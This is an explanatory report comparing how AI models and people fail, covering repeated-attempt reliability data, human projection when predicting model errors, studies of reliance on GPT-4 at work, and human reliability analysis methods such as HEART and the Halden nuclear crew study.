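The table shows five of the models. Its last column shows what the second score would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

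| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Small differences between models on one attempt become large when all 16 attempts must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. Every model almost always got at least one of the 16 attempts right, with scores from 98.5% to 100%. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

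All five models did much better over 16 attempts than they would have if their errors were independent, which means that their failures were clustered. A model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. Roughly half of the models' shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because they nearly always solve at least one prompt in a family. That criterion is easy to meet, and the results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that its few failures did reflect a lack of ability. Given four attempts at a single prompt, it succeeded at least once 97.9% of the time and on all four 97.5% of the time. It seems to have been almost perfectly consistent but unable to do about 2% of the prompts. An engineer could find failures like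 these by running each prompt once, while finding the erratic failures of weaker models takes repeated tests.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports similar inconsistency among 12 models that each carried out a medical assessment task three times. Several were flawless on the runs they completed but failed another outright, so a single trial could have ranked them among the best.

### A good answer says little about the next prompt

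If a person can count the mugs in one picture, we expect them to manage a similar picture with the mugs rearranged. For the models, success on one prompt was a surprisingly weak sign of success on a similar one. Kelly and colleagues measured how strongly a model's results on the four prompts in a family were correlated, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means that the model passes or fails all four together. For the top 12 models, the figure was between 0.09 and 0.20. When one of these models had trouble with a family, it usually had trouble with exactly one prompt and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts.

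Gemini 4 Carbon is typical. It had a 93.8% chance of getting a given prompt right four times in a row. If its results on the four prompts in a family were unrelated, it would get the whole family right 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴), but it actually did so 80.5% of the time.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a related problem in prompts derived from existing benchmarks. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 got 96% of single prompts right, but it got every prompt right in 88% of sets of similar prompts. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, the figures were 83% and 40%.

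This is probably the clearest contrast with people's shared learning curve, but nobody gave people the variants or asked them to repeat a task, so we can't say how much more erratic the models are than people. Some human errors on these prompts were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, and a person who slips on one version could easily get the next one right.

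Other models tended to fail on the same prompts. In families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. It accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three prompts together accounted for 11. The researchers had checked the family for ambiguity and found none.

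So the failures were not random, even though they look arbitrary when only one model is examined. Something about particular prompts makes many models fail, and a developer could use one model's failures to find prompts worth testing on another. But a second model may be a poor backup for the first. This may also be true in medicine, where *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that different model families made identical errors on the hardest questions.

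The mistakes also had recognisable forms. In about 73% of the wrong answers, the model misread an image, most often by getting a position or direction wrong or miscounting objects. More than half of the counting errors were off by one. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise, much as the models did in the riddle experiment. An AI judge classified the mistakes, so the percentages are approximate, but a second judge from another company chose the same cause 84% of the time.

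### Are hard tasks for people hard for machines?

Kelly and colleagues ranked the 19 categories that had at least five original prompts by human accuracy and by model accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

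The broader groups showed the same reversal. People scored 76% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 84% on vision, while the models averaged 98% and 83%. The human scores cover all 315 candidate families and the model scores cover only the 136 that passed the filters, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across all 315 families, the five models that helped select the original prompts showed the same order as the model averages, so the difference in prompts does not seem to explain the reversal.

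The selection of prompts is a bigger problem. As with *SABRE*, the researchers kept items because models had failed them, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, which shows that the weaknesses persisted in later models but doesn't make the prompts representative.

Selection may also have helped produce the reversal. Leading models nearly always solve simple deductions, so an author who needs a deduction that defeats one will presumably have to write something convoluted, which people will also struggle with. An author who wants a counting error can use a picture that people find much easier. The prompts would then be hardest for people in the categories where models are strongest, even if everyday tasks had roughly the same order of difficulty for both. The −0.64 is therefore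 good evidence that models have weak spots where people don't expect them, but poor evidence that tasks that are harder for people are generally easier for models.

Earlier evidence suggests that how hard people find a task can help predict where models fail. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing information. They rated difficulty within each task using a measure that matched people's sense of it, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram. In almost every case, models made more errors as difficulty rose.

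These results can be reconciled, because Zhou and colleagues mostly compared easier and harder versions of one task, such as short and long anagrams, while the −0.64 figure comes from comparing different kinds of task. A manager might reasonably expect a model to do worse on longer sums than on shorter ones, but a model that handles long sums may still fail to count mugs. Within the final set of *Humanity's First Exam*, the prompts that were harder for people were not harder for models. Models scored 89% on original prompts that all four people had solved and 93% on those that three had solved. This is a weak test because the filters had already removed everything that people found hard.

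Zhou and colleagues also looked for a safe zone, a level of difficulty below which models made no errors, and mostly did not find one. One of their examples is a model that can apparently add 50-digit numbers but fails to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and it still made some errors on easy ones. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

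That finding is now partly out of date. The study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, and extended reasoning greatly improves calculation and rule-following. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its 16-attempt score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the same mathematical and rule-following tasks, even though each prompt had defeated some earlier model. There may therefore be a nearly error-free zone for some kinds of simple text task, but there is still none for vision.

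### Mistakes that models and people share

Language models learn from human writing, so we might expect them to pick up some human mistakes. The best-studied example is *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People are more likely to accept the argument "all mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" than the same argument about lizards. Neither conclusion follows from its premises, but the flaw is easier to notice with lizards because they aren't mammals.

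Like people, language models often mistake plausible conclusions for valid ones. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) credits Lampinen and colleagues with first showing that models judge arguments more accurately when the conclusions are plausible. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), later studies by Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models prefer plausible conclusions whether or not they follow from the premises, and later work by Balappanawar and colleagues found similar effects in other forms of logical argument.

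A designer who knows about belief bias in people can therefore make a reasonable guess about where a model will go wrong, but the resemblance is limited. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found belief bias in most of them. It also found that the models were strong at judging the formal structure of an argument and weak at judging whether its conclusion was plausible, which is the opposite of the usual human pattern. People and models can also both do worse, on average, on believable but invalid arguments and still fail on different ones.

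The wording of a problem can also affect both people and machines. People judge the same option differently when its description stresses gains rather than losses, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. Suri and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5, like human participants, rated a product more effective when they described its features positively. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

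More recently, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports a small but systematic difference in how models and people interpret the language of probability. Most models put words such as "likely" and "unlikely" in a coherent order, but attach higher probabilities to them than people do. If a model writes that side effects are unlikely, a patient may think the risk is lower than the model estimated. Asking the models to explain their answers made them more consistent but didn't correct the bias. A developer can plan around such a regular difference fairly easily by measuring it and having the model give a number instead.

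Developers can sometimes plan around belief bias too. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates each argument into formal logic and passes it to a theorem prover, a conventional program that checks whether the conclusion follows. Whether the conclusion sounds true has no effect on the prover's check. The translation can still be wrong, but the designers could leave the final judgement to the prover without predicting which arguments would mislead a model.

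## Can people predict where an AI system will fail?

A machine can fail on quite different cases from people and still be easy to plan around if someone can predict which cases those are. The person predicting is often a user or supervisor who has a general impression of the system but no test results. Several experiments have asked people in this position to predict a machine's successes and failures, and some also asked for predictions about other people.

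Most of these experiments used systems that are now old, which matters more for some results than for others. People may mispredict a machine because it behaves oddly or because they misunderstand it. A new model can behave less oddly, but people may still misunderstand it.

### Are machines harder to predict than people?

In the most direct comparison, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023, *Human control redressed*) showed 119 students recordings of a video game in which a spacecraft tries to land between two flags on the moon. The pilot was either a person or a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. The researchers chose the recordings so that both kinds of pilot succeeded equally often. Each recording stopped between half and three-quarters of the way through the flight, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. Each student made 20 guesses about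 each kind of pilot, with 8 Swiss francs at stake on one randomly chosen guess from each set.

This table gives the share of guesses that were correct. Some students knew which pilot was flying and others did not.

| | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, pilot unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
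| Failed landings, pilot unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Overall, students were about 9 percentage points less accurate about the AI pilot. Because 60% of the landings succeeded, guessing "success" every time would have scored 60%, while the students' combined score for the AI pilot works out to about 58%. They received no feedback during the task, so they had no way to learn how often the pilots succeeded.

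Knowing whether a person or the network was flying made no difference, so the cause was probably how each of them flew. People usually steadied the craft in the middle of the screen and then came down between the flags. The network tended to steer outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the middle. A student who saw the craft drift to one side may well have expected a failure.

The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. When Kandul and colleagues asked how many guesses they had got right, they gave similar numbers for both pilots. Each student had played 30 rounds of the game before guessing, and those who landed more often were no better at predicting either pilot. They thought they were better, though, and overall estimated their accuracy about 2 points higher for every 10 points of extra landing success. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes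 that experienced operators will be good at supervising a machine, although the students landed only 10.5% of their own attempts, so few of them were skilled.

The study used one network and one human pilot, and the students' practice rounds had taught them how a person flies but not how the network does. With feedback, they might have learned to predict the network quite quickly. The result is good evidence that unfamiliar behaviour is hard to predict at first, but it doesn't show how long the difficulty lasts.

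People have also tried to forecast the answers of a language model. In August 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, an online game in which players state the probability that GPT-4 will answer a question correctly. The 28 questions range from naming the capital of France to finding the best move in noughts and crosses. The game scores each forecast by its *log loss*:

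loss = −ln(probability the player gave to what actually happened)

A lower loss is better, and a player who always says 50% has a loss of 0.69 per question. According to Carlini's results page, the average loss among other players was above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, and the average over all 28 is about 1.4.

The scores are compatible with fairly good guesses and poor *calibration*, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the guesses are right. One very confident mistake adds a lot to the average loss. If every player had been 99.9% sure each time and right four times out of five, the average loss would have been 1.38, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

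The game also has no human comparison, so it can't show that GPT-4 was harder to predict than a person. The players chose to take part. Carlini asked readers to suggest questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, so GPT-4's performance on them was probably harder to predict than its performance on everyday requests. The questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently.

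### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux offer an explanation for such mistakes, which they call *human projection*. People assume that what is hard or easy for a person is also hard or easy for an AI system. In their model, the difficulty that someone expects a task to have for an AI is a mixture:

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

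If λ is 0, the person accurately sees which tasks are difficult for the machine, and if λ is 1, the person interprets the machine's answers as if a human test-taker had given them.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults recruited online and to ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version). ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. The share of people who got a problem wrong explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

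Another 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's answers. For each extra percentage point of people who had failed a problem, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by 0.32 points, about half as much as when participants predicted another person's answers. So they allowed for ChatGPT being different from people, but not fully. On average, they would give it a 16-point lower chance on a problem that 60% of people failed than on one that 10% failed, although ChatGPT's record gave them little reason to.

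Participants also judged ChatGPT's results by what people find easy or hard. Each participant learned how ChatGPT had done on one problem and then revised an estimate of how it would do on another. Estimates fell further when ChatGPT had failed a problem that people find easy, and rose further when it had solved one that people find hard.

The same habit can discourage people from using a helpful tool. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on the website ParentData.org. Most of its answers are very helpful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back would be as useless as a baby food recommendation, but the mistake would be understandable rather than bizarre.

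The researchers collected pairs of real errors like these, which other parents had rated equally unhelpful. They showed the understandable errors to 451 current or expectant parents and the bizarre ones to 454. Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% more in the group that saw the bizarre errors, and trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 39% of that group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Fewer of them then used the chatbot (1.3% compared with 3.3%), but those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

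Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the difference came from how people interpret errors. It is less clear whether the parents were wrong, since a bizarre mistake might be a worse sign than an ordinary one, even in a machine. Checking that would require many chatbots whose overall quality is known.

### What wrong predictions cost

Developers usually compare models by asking them all the same questions. In practice, people give a model the questions they think it can answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore measure a model's performance as

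performance in use = Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer. t is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions to f that are x, and the sum runs over all questions. On an ordinary benchmark, those shares are the same for every model. When users choose what to ask, the shares depend on what they believe about each model, so a model can become more capable and still get a lower score.

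In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users work out that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, so they ask it only arithmetic questions, and it gets 100% of them right. They see the stronger model do multivariable calculus and trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, it gets 67% of their questions right.

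With 100 questions in each subject, the stronger model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the weaker model gives 100 right answers and none wrong. The user is worse off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. That is very likely true for a doctor's prescriptions, but it isn't for a pub quiz.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether this happens with real models. They collected 18,972 judgements in which a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. But the changes that did occur were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict them fairly well. The researchers then used BERT to estimate what people would believe about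 eight models of the time.

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, but it came last for a user who insists on being 99% sure. At the 99% level it scored 0.379 out of 1, while the top score was 0.392, for a much smaller model called Alpaca. That gap amounts to only one or two percentage points of confidence, because the score at this level depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The beliefs were also simulated, and nobody in the study chose whether to use GPT-4. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse in use, but these scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

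Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and told them after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Half the problems were "blue" and half were "green". The AI solved 66% of each kind, while people solved 78% of the blue problems and only 23% of the green ones, so the best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI.

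At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more problems of each colour. For some of them, the AI had a name and typed out its answers as ChatGPT does. In that group, 34% assigned every problem to the AI and 55% chose the best policy. Among others, who saw the AI described as a black box with no human touches, 15% assigned it every problem and 73% chose the best policy. The two groups differed only in how the AI was presented, so its odd pattern of abilities can't explain the gap. Assigning everything to the AI was also a fairly small mistake, since it would solve 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

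*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues with 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group. The title refers to the unevenness of what AI can do, since it can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to a professional. About half the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, which GPT-4 could do well. Those with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work than those without it.

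The other consultants advised a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed an important clue in the interviews. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from Harvard Business School's digital institute, D3, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer. The figure was 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. Each group had only about 120 people, so the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the training clearly didn't solve the problem.

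The consultants with AI also spent less time on the case, 26 minutes with the training and 31 without it, compared with 38 for those working alone. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI users' recommendations more persuasive, even when they were wrong. A manager who judges recommendations by the quality of the argument would therefore have been less likely to spot a bad one.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand case after several rounds of testing to make sure that GPT-4 would need human guidance. The results show how much harm relying on a model for the wrong task can do, but not how often professionals rely on one this way. The researchers also didn't ask the consultants to predict GPT-4's performance beforehand, so some may have had doubts until they read its answer. The consultants used the model as it stood in April 2023, and a current one might well find the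 clue in the interviews. Even so, their readiness to accept a plausible analysis could still lead to errors on tasks that newer models get wrong.

### Can people guess what a machine sees?

People sometimes have better intuitions about machines than these results suggest. An adversary can create an image that looks like coloured blobs or television static to a person, but that an image classifier labels with high confidence as a bagel or a robin. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess the label. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with the machine's label and one random alternative. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, participants chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them still beat chance.

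That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that a participant needed to match the machine on only 2 of the 48 images to count as above chance. The average participant matched it on 10% of the images, compared with the 2% expected from guessing, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

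Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random alternatives with harder ones. For an image containing a bright orange curve, which the machine had called a volcano, participants chose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which could plausibly contain that shape and colour. Across ten images, participants agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People seem to use colour and shape to rule out implausible answers, which helps only when most of the alternatives are implausible. The researchers also produced new images on which people did no better than chance.

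Even the successful results don't show that people can predict whether a machine will fail, because participants knew that the machine had given each strange image a label and only had to work out which one. A safety engineer usually has to decide whether an image will fool the machine at all. This kind of intuition might help the engineer understand an error afterwards or guess what form it will take, but it is less useful for finding the images that cause errors. The first experiments also used AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, so their details are weak evidence about current vision models.

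### Can people learn a model's weak spots?

If people start with the wrong idea of a model, the obvious remedy is to tell them where it fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, first asked whether models have weak spots worth teaching. They used two measures for any group of similar questions:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of the model's errors

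error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A weak spot with low coverage is hardly worth remembering, and one with a low error ratio will make users avoid the model on questions it usually gets right. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model must get at least one in three questions in a weak spot wrong.

They applied this test to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each requires. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five weak spots, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who knew about it would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Sorting the problems another way might reveal more weak spots, but it makes sense that a better model would have fewer of them to teach users about.

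In an earlier attempt at such teaching, in 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 Turbo was weak on a large set of exam questions. The lesson did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues repeated the lesson with 20 people, a mix of doctoral students in language technology and their friends, but asked them only whether they would use the model for each question. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating the model's failures.

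The two results are compatible. Someone who learns not to trust a model on anatomy still has to answer the anatomy question, and may know less anatomy than the model does. An organisation could make better use of knowing that the model is unreliable on anatomy, because it can pass the question to an anatomist.

The lesson also made some predictions worse. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied the warnings to questions they didn't fit. The study was small, and it compared people's answers with their own earlier answers to the same questions, so part of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also long out of date, so the warnings are now of little use. The finding that people can learn from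 a list of weak spots may carry over to newer models, if somebody keeps the list up to date.

A model's own forecasts are an imperfect guide to where it will fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model in a 2025 test overestimated how many of 1,140 Python tasks it would solve. Most models still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. The test excluded extended reasoning because a model could use it to solve the task before making its forecast.

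### Does human intuition work better on newer models?

The finding that ChatGPT 3.5 failed a fifth of school mathematics problems, easy or hard, is about one old model. Leading models now make very few mistakes on simple mathematical tasks. Human projection is a habit of the people making the predictions, so it could easily persist with newer models and lead to different mistakes. For example, a user who sees a current model solve a very hard problem may wrongly trust it to count the mugs in a picture.

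But projection can work for some tasks, because people and models find the same things hard. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with language models on everyday reasoning, such as working out where things are in relation to each other. People answered 71% of the questions correctly, and their accuracy across question categories correlated at 0.89 with that of a model from Google's Gemma 4 family. Someone who assumed that the model would struggle where people do would have done well, at least at predicting which categories it would find harder.

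*SciPredict* (2026) gives similar evidence from a more specialised task, predicting the results of scientific experiments. Models were more accurate on the experiments that human experts considered easier and more feasible to predict. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. By contrast, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that in mathematics and programming, what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people consider difficult. The researchers could detect signs of this difficulty in a model's internal activity before it answered, but ordinary users cannot see those signs.

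These three studies measured how hard tasks are for people and for models, but did not ask users to bet on a model's answers. They suggest that before relying on experts' sense of difficulty, a manager should check it against the model's results on that kind of work. A few dozen tasks the experts have already rated could be enough to show whether the ones they rated easy are also easy for the model, though finding its rare failures would take far more.

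## How well are human errors mapped?

The argument's second premise is that people have catalogued human errors and the conditions that produce them. Psychologists have indeed sorted errors into types, and engineers have spent decades trying to estimate their probabilities, mostly for nuclear power stations. But the argument is about unfamiliar situations, so the catalogue needs to work there too.

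### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The best-known classification of human errors comes from the psychologist James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990). A *slip* is an action that doesn't go as the person intended, such as a nurse reaching for one drug and picking up the ampoule beside it. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to restart a pump after an interruption. A *mistake* is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong plan, such as carefully preparing a dose that doesn't suit the patient. A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without a wish to cause harm, such as skipping a second check on a busy ward.

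Reason combined these types with three levels of behaviour described by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the *skill* level, people carry out practised actions with little conscious attention. At the *rule* level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a rule that fits. At the *knowledge* level, no rule fits, so they must reason from what they understand. A driver changes gear at the skill level, gives way at a junction at the rule level, and works out what to do about failed brakes at the knowledge level. Slips and lapses occur mainly at the skill level, and mistakes at the other two.

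In the standard classification of human error, Reason considered errors at the skill and rule levels largely predictable, because people tend to do whatever they usually do in similar circumstances. Someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday may turn off towards the office. Reason called such errors "strong but wrong", a phrase that would also fit the vision models that counted two ears on a four-eared rabbit. At the knowledge level, where people deal with unfamiliar situations, Reason thought errors take more varied forms, which makes them harder to predict. People work at this level less often, but a larger share of their attempts fail.

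### Putting numbers on human error

Engineers who want to know how often people will fail use *human reliability analysis*. It estimates a *human error probability*, the chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. One of the simplest methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985. The analyst chooses the closest of nine general types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and then multiplies that probability by a factor for each adverse condition:

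factor = (multiplier − 1) × assessed proportion + 1

The multiplier is the largest factor by which the condition should increase errors. The assessed proportion is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of the condition's full effect applies to the task. A proportion of 0 gives a factor of 1 (no change), and a proportion of 1 gives the full multiplier.

Suppose a technician has to return a pump to service by following a written procedure, with some checking. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the method's tables, which give this type of task a nominal probability of 0.003. The technician rarely handles this kind of pump, so the analyst judges unfamiliarity (×17) to be half present. Time is a little short, so the analyst judges time shortage (×11) to be one-fifth present:

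0.003 × [(17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1] × [(11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1] = 0.003 × 9 × 3 = 0.081

The two conditions raise the chance of failure from about 0.003 to about 0.08. The tables give a range for the nominal probability, from 0.0008 to 0.007, so the raised chance could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.19 even if everyone agrees about the conditions. If a second analyst thinks unfamiliarity is only a quarter present, the central estimate falls to 0.045.

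Unfamiliarity has the largest multiplier of the 38 conditions in the original method. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), Bell and Williams revised some of the others after reviewing research published since the 1980s.

| Condition | Original multiplier | After the 2016 review |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation (rare or novel) | 17 | 17 |
| Shortage of time | 11 | 11 |
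| Distraction or interruption | not listed | 4 |
| Operator inexperience | 3 | 3 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Time of day (worst at about 3 a.m.) | not listed | 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for each 24 hours of lost sleep |

On HEART's figures, novelty matters much more than tiredness or distraction, which people often mention when they describe the familiar patterns of human error, as Schneier and Sanders did. The method's most error-prone type of task is a totally unfamiliar one, performed at speed with no real idea of the consequences, and its nominal error probability is 0.55. If these numbers are even roughly right, people also become much less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. HEART doesn't show whether novelty affects machines more or less than people, but anyone who counts it only against machines leaves out the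 largest item in a standard table of human error.

The numbers also don't show which mistake a person will make. An analyst can calculate that the technician has an 8% chance of failing without knowing whether the technician will open the wrong valve or leave the right one shut. The probability alone is enough for some purposes. For example, a manager might schedule an independent check either way.

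The evidence behind the multipliers is thinner than their precision suggests. Bell and Williams assessed some 25,000 papers and abstracts and found 180 with usable error data and at least ten participants in each study condition, an average of fewer than five papers for each of the 38 original error-producing conditions. They judged 32 of the 38 fit for purpose, some because they found new support and others because they found nothing to contradict the old figure. For the effect of having unnecessary people present, they found one relevant study in 30 years, in which learners were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was there. Williams was reviewing his own method, but he and Bell openly acknowledge substantial gaps in the research. They are more confident about which conditions matter, and in roughly what order, than about the size of each effect.

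HEART also relies on the analyst to classify the task. Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, asked eight experienced nurses to classify giving an intravenous drug in a neonatal intensive care unit. The group settled on a completely familiar, highly practised task, but some of the nurses had suggested a complex task that requires a high level of understanding and skill. The original HEART tables give these two types nominal error probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.16, a 400-fold difference. The nurses knew the job well, so the difficulty was in matching real work to HEART's categories.

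### Do the estimates match what people do?

In the 1990s the human factors researcher Barry Kirwan tested three methods, HEART, THERP and JHEDI, on tasks whose real error rates Kirwan knew but the analysts did not. THERP breaks a job into small steps and looks up an error probability for each one in a handbook. Thirty practitioners took part, ten for each method. According to Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values overall, and also individually for 23 of the 30 practitioners. Precision averaged 72% and ranged from 60% to 87%.

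Precision here means the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. If people fail at a task 3 times in 1,000, any estimate from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100 counts as precise. More than a quarter of estimates fell outside even this wide margin. This is still much better than guessing, because real error probabilities range from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in 10,000. An engineer could use such estimates to find the weakest steps in a process, but would be unwise to rely on a single estimate to show that a particular step is safe.

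Kirwan's test used tasks with known error rates, but nobody has such rates for a new kind of emergency. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), a later report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, came closer to that situation by comparing analysts' predictions with the performance of real control room crews. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how 14 licensed crews would handle simulated accidents in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. The crews did not know about the accidents in advance, and the people who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

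Each accident had a basic and a complicated version. In one accident, a tube breaks inside a steam generator, and the crew must work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. The crews were trained operators with detailed emergency procedures, and all 14 managed this in the basic version. In the complicated version, the radiation readings that normally point to the leak had failed, and without them 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task as required.

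Even without the highest and lowest figure for each task, the analysts' estimates differed by a factor of about 10 for one type of accident and up to about 100 for the other. The analysts did better at predicting which tasks would be hard. Taken together, their estimates mostly fell as the tasks became easier, though individual teams often got the order wrong. No method did best throughout, and none was reliably cautious, although some regulators had assumed that certain methods always would be.

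Many teams underestimated the failure rate on the hardest tasks. One team gave a probability of 0.025 to a failure that every crew then committed. It had assumed that crews in the right set of procedures had already diagnosed the problem, so it estimated only the chance that they would carry out the steps badly. But the crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant as they worked. In another accident, two of the three water-level readings for the steam generators were wrong. Some crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they didn't react to the suspicious readings on their displays. Seven of the ten crews with usable data failed to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry.

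All seven of those crews then started the cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged, which was better than the analysts expected. Most teams of analysts had assumed, as is common practice, that a crew that had failed once would be more likely to fail again, and one team put the chance of this second failure at 0.31. If that figure were right, all seven crews would succeed about 7% of the time, so the result is only moderate evidence against it. The recovery makes sense, though, because the plant's condition had changed and given the crews new information.

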